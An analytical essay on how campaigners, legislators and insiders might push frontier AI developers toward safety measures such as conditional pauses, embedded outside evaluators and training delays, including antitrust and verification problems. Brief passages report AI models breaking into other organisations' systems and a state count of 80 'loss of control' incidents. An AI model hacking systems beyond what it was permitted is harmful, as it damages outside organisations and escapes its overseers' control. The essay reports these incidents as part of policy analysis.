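OpenAI and Anthropic both have brands that a campaign could damage. Anthropic's is probably more exposed because it presents itself as the careful developer, so any lapse looks hypocritical. A developer's reputation also affects whom it can hire. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become "much more interested" in the practice. He isn't neutral about his own company's influence, but his account fits the idea that scarce researchers have more leverage than subscribers.

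Customers can switch easily, as many did when they left ChatGPT for Claude. Switching puts pressure on a company that does something its rival doesn't, such as signing a contract that might allow surveillance. But it doesn't discourage companies from racing to build more capable AI, because the money goes to another frontier developer in the same race.

Campaigners also lack a good secondary target. Kinko's could stop buying from Boise Cascade at little cost, but the companies that sell chips and computing power to AI developers earn more when the developers grow faster. Banks have little influence over a company that can raise $81 billion by selling shares, as Anthropic did in November. The developers depend most on their own senior staff.

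The harm has become easier to see. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all acknowledged in 2026 that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. But the damage was small, and the public often depends on the companies to hear about it. Google's model hacked three companies in May, but Google didn't disclose this until September, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked. The harm that campaigners fear most, losing control of much more capable systems, hasn't happened, so they can't film it as animal welfare campaigners filmed caged hens.

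Governments are not neutral. The Pentagon punished Anthropic for insisting on limits on military use, and California sued OpenAI in November. The state's attorney general counts 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A developer may therefore lose federal contracts for accepting a campaign's demand or end up in state court for refusing it.

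That leaves two conditions, a bearable cost and a promise that outsiders can check. Both depend on what campaigners ask for.

### Few companies to persuade, but any of them can refuse

A campaign against five companies needs to persuade only the handful of executives who make most of the relevant decisions. But if each company independently has an 80 per cent chance of agreeing, the chance that all five agree is only 33 per cent (0.8⁵).

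How much one company's refusal matters depends on the demand. A company that gives up caged eggs helps the hens that supply it, whatever other companies do. If four of five AI developers publish honest safety reports, the public learns about four of them. But if four pause and the fifth continues, the fifth may still build the dangerous model that the pause was meant to prevent. It might take longer, because it would have less competition and fewer ideas to borrow from rivals.

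When Anthropic announced a delay on November 30, critics pointed out that Google wasn't slowing down. Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a piece hostile to Anthropic's proposals. Amodei similarly thinks self-regulation on safety isn't enough, because a single company that doesn't comply could endanger the public, as Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports.

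### Applying the rule to four demands

Under the earlier rule, a company concedes when the cost of complying (c) plus the profit lost to rivals (l) is no more than the expected harm (q·h) plus the reward (r). The figures below are invented, in millions of dollars, for one developer. Both pauses last six months.

| Demand | c | l | c + l | q | h | r | q·h + r | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
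| Publish a safety policy | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0.5 | 50 | 5 | 30 | Concedes |
| Admit outside evaluators | 50 | 100 | 150 | 0.4 | 400 | 20 | 180 | Concedes narrowly |
| Pause alone | 1,000 | 8,000 | 9,000 | 0.25 | 4,000 | 200 | 1,200 | Refuses |
| Pause once the others have | 1,000 | 100 | 1,100 | 0.25 | 4,000 | 200 | 1,200 | Concedes narrowly |

Publishing a policy is so easy for a developer that a weak campaign is enough to secure one. But campaigners no longer gain much by asking, because California and New York law already require developers to publish one, as Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes.

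Allowing outside evaluators is a bigger concession for a developer, mainly because they might reveal trade secrets. The developer can reduce that risk by insisting on the right to redact their reports, so campaigners should expect it to agree to evaluators and then argue about redactions.

To make the developer pause while its rivals continue, a campaign would have to raise the harm it threatens from $4 billion to about $35 billion, which is more than it could plausibly threaten. If the rivals have paused too, the $4 billion threat is enough, because the developer loses few customers to them.

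Signing a conditional pledge is much cheaper than carrying it out. If the developer sees only a 5 per cent chance that its rivals will meet the condition, signing has an expected cost of $55 million (0.05 × $1,100 million). A company might therefore sign because it expects never to have to pause, so its signature would be weak evidence of what it would do if its rivals met the condition.

The $100 million margin in the last row is also small. If a rival's secret training would cost the developer another $3 billion, the developer would refuse to pause if it saw more than about a 3 per cent chance of such cheating (100 ÷ 3,000). On these numbers, better verification would do more to bring about a joint pause than a larger protest would.

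The rule leaves out what the developer gains if a joint pause makes a disaster less likely. Executives who take that risk seriously would need less pressure, which may be why some have called for slower development.

### What a conditional pause would need

In June 2026 Anthropic came close to a conditional pledge. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes an essay in which the company wrote that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. But Anthropic was predicting its own behaviour, and it named no other company and made no promise that anyone could hold it to.

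According to the same essay, a credible pause would require several well-resourced developers in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to confirm that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides. An open letter in 2023 asked developers to stop training for six months without providing for any of this. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused. Felstead thinks this was because none could be confident the others would follow.

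Confirming that a developer has stopped training new models is difficult because its data centres would keep running to serve customers. To tell the two kinds of work apart, inspectors would probably need records of how the company uses its chips and interviews with staff. They would also need a rule for small experiments, which can make the next large training run more efficient. Anthropic's delay allows smaller-scale research to continue, and Amodei acknowledges that this will make up for some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

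A pause that starts when models reach a certain capability also needs a measure that is comparable across companies. OpenAI has proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that developers calculate it differently, so their figures are hard to compare.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes embedded evaluators as the main way to verify such commitments. These are outside specialists who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. They could tell rivals that training had stopped without revealing how the company trains its models.

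### Why antitrust law stands in the way

American antitrust law usually weighs the harm an agreement does to competition against its benefits. But courts treat some agreements between competitors, including agreements to limit output, as illegal without hearing any justification. Felstead warns that a joint pause could fall into that category, because the developers would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

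The antitrust risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. If each company decides for itself under public pressure, it runs little risk, because there is no agreement. A formal contract to pause together is the riskiest option. Separate contracts with a shared auditor, who tests the models and tells developers when to stop, would be easier to defend but still risky. The features that make a pause believable, such as firm commitments and penalties for cheating, are also the best evidence that competitors made an agreement.

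Conditional pledges are hard to place on this scale. Each company would make its own public promise, but none would take effect without the others, so a plaintiff could argue that the promises amount to an agreement. Safety might not work as a defence, because the Supreme Court once rejected an engineering association's claim that competitive bidding would endanger the public.

Even a developer that expected to win an antitrust case might prefer to avoid years of litigation and the threat of triple damages. A lawsuit or investigation can weaken a joint promise long before a court rules on it, as the soy traders and the advertisers' alliance GARM found. Campaigners who want a joint pause therefore need help from government. Amodei has asked for limited antitrust exemptions for cooperation on safety, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*. A law that required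 developers to stop at a certain point would largely remove the antitrust risk, because they would not have to agree among themselves to stop.

Less ambitious cooperation may be possible sooner. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) also considers joint safety testing and information sharing, which don't require companies to keep products off the market.

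### Chinese developers and open-weight models

Amodei estimates in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If he is right, Chinese developers could catch up during an American pause of about a year if they kept their current pace. Western campaigns have little influence over Chinese developers because they can't easily threaten those companies' sales or reputation in China.

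This is one of Amodei's reasons for rejecting a complete pause. He would instead slow Chinese developers by restricting their access to advanced chips and to data centres abroad. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who is more worried about its risks than Amodei is, thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests and that the concern is manageable. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz asks Amodei whether he would want an indefinite pause if China joined it, which would show whether China is his real objection.

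Open-weight models are harder to control by pressing companies, because anyone can download and run them. A company can withdraw a model it offers only through its own service, but it can't recall the copies once it has published the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Campaigners can still press a company not to publish its next model, but they can't press everyone who already has the last one. A pause could leave those users free to modify existing models, though few of them have the computing power to train a much more capable one.

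### How developers have treated their own promises

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the revised policy, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This fits the rule well, because a company with a large lead loses little business by stopping, while one with close rivals may lose a lot. The change also shows that a promise is weak when the company that made it can rewrite it, whereas brands that wanted to leave the Bangladesh Accord had to wait for a contract to expire.

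Amodei made a less demanding promise on September 12, when he committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators. Sam Altman said the same day that OpenAI would do the same. No campaign had to target OpenAI first, which supports Amodei's belief that developers copy one another's good practices. But both companies were also under pressure after the summer's security incidents.

Anthropic began to carry out its promise within about five weeks. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had started work at the company. Six METR employees received company equipment, office space and access to internal systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require redactions, which METR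 may criticise publicly.

METR's first report under this arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), came out in November and discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions, including an estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. That estimate was awkward for a company calling for a slowdown, so METR evidently had some independence. But readers have to trust METR's judgement without seeing much of the evidence. This would matter less for verifying a pause, because rivals would mainly need to know whether training had stopped.

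OpenAI's version is weaker. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on November 16, names four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety research group, objects that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for such arrangements and that it expects to deepen the ones it has.

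Altman had promised "employee level" access but hadn't said what that included. OpenAI now presents the assessments as support for its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six companies signed on September 29 (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #83*). Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's earlier, stronger pledge. A group that tracks only the accord might therefore record that OpenAI kept its promise without noticing that it had broken the earlier one.

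The accord had no detailed timetable at first. On December 3 the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31 and to set minimum internal standards by January 31, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by January 31. Outsiders can at least check whether the companies hire the auditors, though they can't learn much from an auditor's name about what it can inspect.

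### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. He said that no incident had caused the delay and that the company would use the time to improve security and alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend). It would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January. It was also moving more than 100 additional employees to alignment, security and related work, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*.

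Anthropic's six-week delay is a small exception to the prediction that a developer won't slow down alone. Six weeks is less than the few months that usually separate American developers, so Anthropic risks losing only some of its position. Its shares rose 15.9 per cent that day. Other news may have contributed, but investors don't seem to have regarded the delay as a serious loss. Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic is sacrificing, because they have to measure the delay against a starting date that Anthropic chose.

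Amodei also announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. He wants Congress to require everyone to wait 60 to 90 days. That is at least four times as long as the wait Anthropic has adopted alone, which gives a rough idea of how much competition matters.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers the 14-day wait absurdly short. He compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing down a little isn't enough. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of Claude would bring AI to a dangerous level, in which case waiting 14 days after each would add 84 days. Amodei describes Anthropic's measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, so the company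 could also drop them sooner.

The delay came 11 days after protesters outside Anthropic demanded a ban on AI that designs its own successors. But Amodei had already called for slower development in September, so the protest probably did little to cause the delay.

### Whether voluntary steps lead to a law

AI developers first published safety policies voluntarily, and then states made them compulsory. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that Anthropic supported transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois. Such laws required little of a company that already published its safety policy. He now wants much stricter rules, modelled on aircraft regulation, that would let a government block the release of a dangerous model.

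The accord may have the opposite effect. Malhotra and colleagues found that voluntary programmes weaken support for regulation most when a whole industry joins, and the accord covers most of the leading American developers. Politicians who oppose a law can cite the accord in their arguments. Unlike Germany's voluntary programme for supply chains, it carries no threat of a law if companies fall short.

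OpenAI's position is less clear. In June, the company proposed a federal framework in the same week that Altman met congressional leaders. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines that framework. But when Altman and Greg Brockman called on November 30 for limits on how far AI may surpass humans, they didn't explain what government should do or what would happen to a company that broke the limits.

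Campaigners should judge a developer by the bills it supports more than by its essays. In October someone leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress, and one of its lobbyists then promised to revise the section on whether federal rules would override state laws. Amodei's November essay says that federal law should mostly be a minimum that states can exceed. The text of the revised bill will be better evidence of what the company wants than the essay is.

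Critics fear that such laws would protect the companies that ask for them. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that only developers with many lawyers could comply with the rules and that nobody would control the regulator. Amodei's proposal partly answers the first objection by exempting smaller companies, but a newcomer would still face the rules once it reached the frontier. The second objection applies to any agency that can block a product, so Amodei also wants safeguards against political favouritism.

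### Three places to put the effort

The case for corporate campaigns is that companies can act quickly and few people make their decisions. Stop the AI Race wants a conditional pledge, which would not need a vote in Congress, and if the former DeepMind researcher Alex Turner is right, a few researchers with scarce skills could press for it effectively. Anthropic let evaluators in about a month after promising to, while Amodei writes that Congress can take several years to act. Even if campaigns can't stop the race, they could win better access for evaluators or protection for staff who raise concerns, and legislators could later copy the arrangements that work.

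Supporters of legislation reply that promises don't cover companies that refuse to make them. The New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) calls the year's hacking incidents a "warning shot". Its signatories, who sponsored three state laws, warn that if researchers can't reliably control their models, much of the digital infrastructure society relies on is at risk. A law would also remove most of the competitive disadvantage and the antitrust problem. The AI workers who signed "Pacing the Frontier" seem to accept some of this reasoning. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reports that they wanted the government's help in case a slowdown becomes necessary. Team Human, a campaign launched in the autumn, goes further and demands an international agreement.

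A law can be easy to satisfy on paper. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's law and kept another as its own policy. He doubts that legislators could write risk-report requirements that a reluctant company couldn't easily game.

Amodei argues that careful people should work inside AI companies because the size of the risk depends on choices made by the people who build AI. A careful developer can publish safety techniques for others to use and attract researchers who care about safety, which gives its rivals a reason to copy it. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and says it works best for the company in the lead.

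He also admits the main objection, that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic encourages its rivals to race towards more powerful AI as well as better safety, and that it could set a good example from second place. Whether Anthropic has reduced the total risk depends on what the other developers would have done without it, which nobody can observe. An employee faces the same question on a smaller scale, since someone else might have taken the job and objected less.

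These strategies can support one another. Company staff can tell legislators what to look for, and a credible bill makes companies more willing to concede. But a group has to choose where to spend its budget, and a campaigner who accepts a job at a developer may find it harder to criticise the company.

### What evidence would decide between them

Strong evidence that corporate campaigns work would be a costly concession from a developer that campaigners had targeted, when similar developers facing the same incidents had conceded nothing. On a smaller scale, if OpenAI gives its evaluators access to internal messages and to more employees after the criticism, that would suggest that naming a specific gap works. Internal records would be better evidence because they could show why managers changed their minds, and California's lawsuit may make some of them public.

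The case for legislation would be stronger if a law changed what a reluctant developer did. Researchers can already study this under state laws by comparing the safety reports of companies that published little before the laws took effect with those of companies that had always published them. A more demanding test would be whether a regulator with the power to block a model ever blocked one from a company with allies in government.

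Working inside a company would look more effective if rivals copied practices that required sacrifices. OpenAI gave up fairly little by promising evaluators, and it has already narrowed that promise. If another leading developer adopts a waiting period like Anthropic's, or delays a model without being forced to by an incident, there would be more evidence for the Race to the Top. Anthropic's decision in January will also be informative, especially if its security work is unfinished and a rival has just released a better model.
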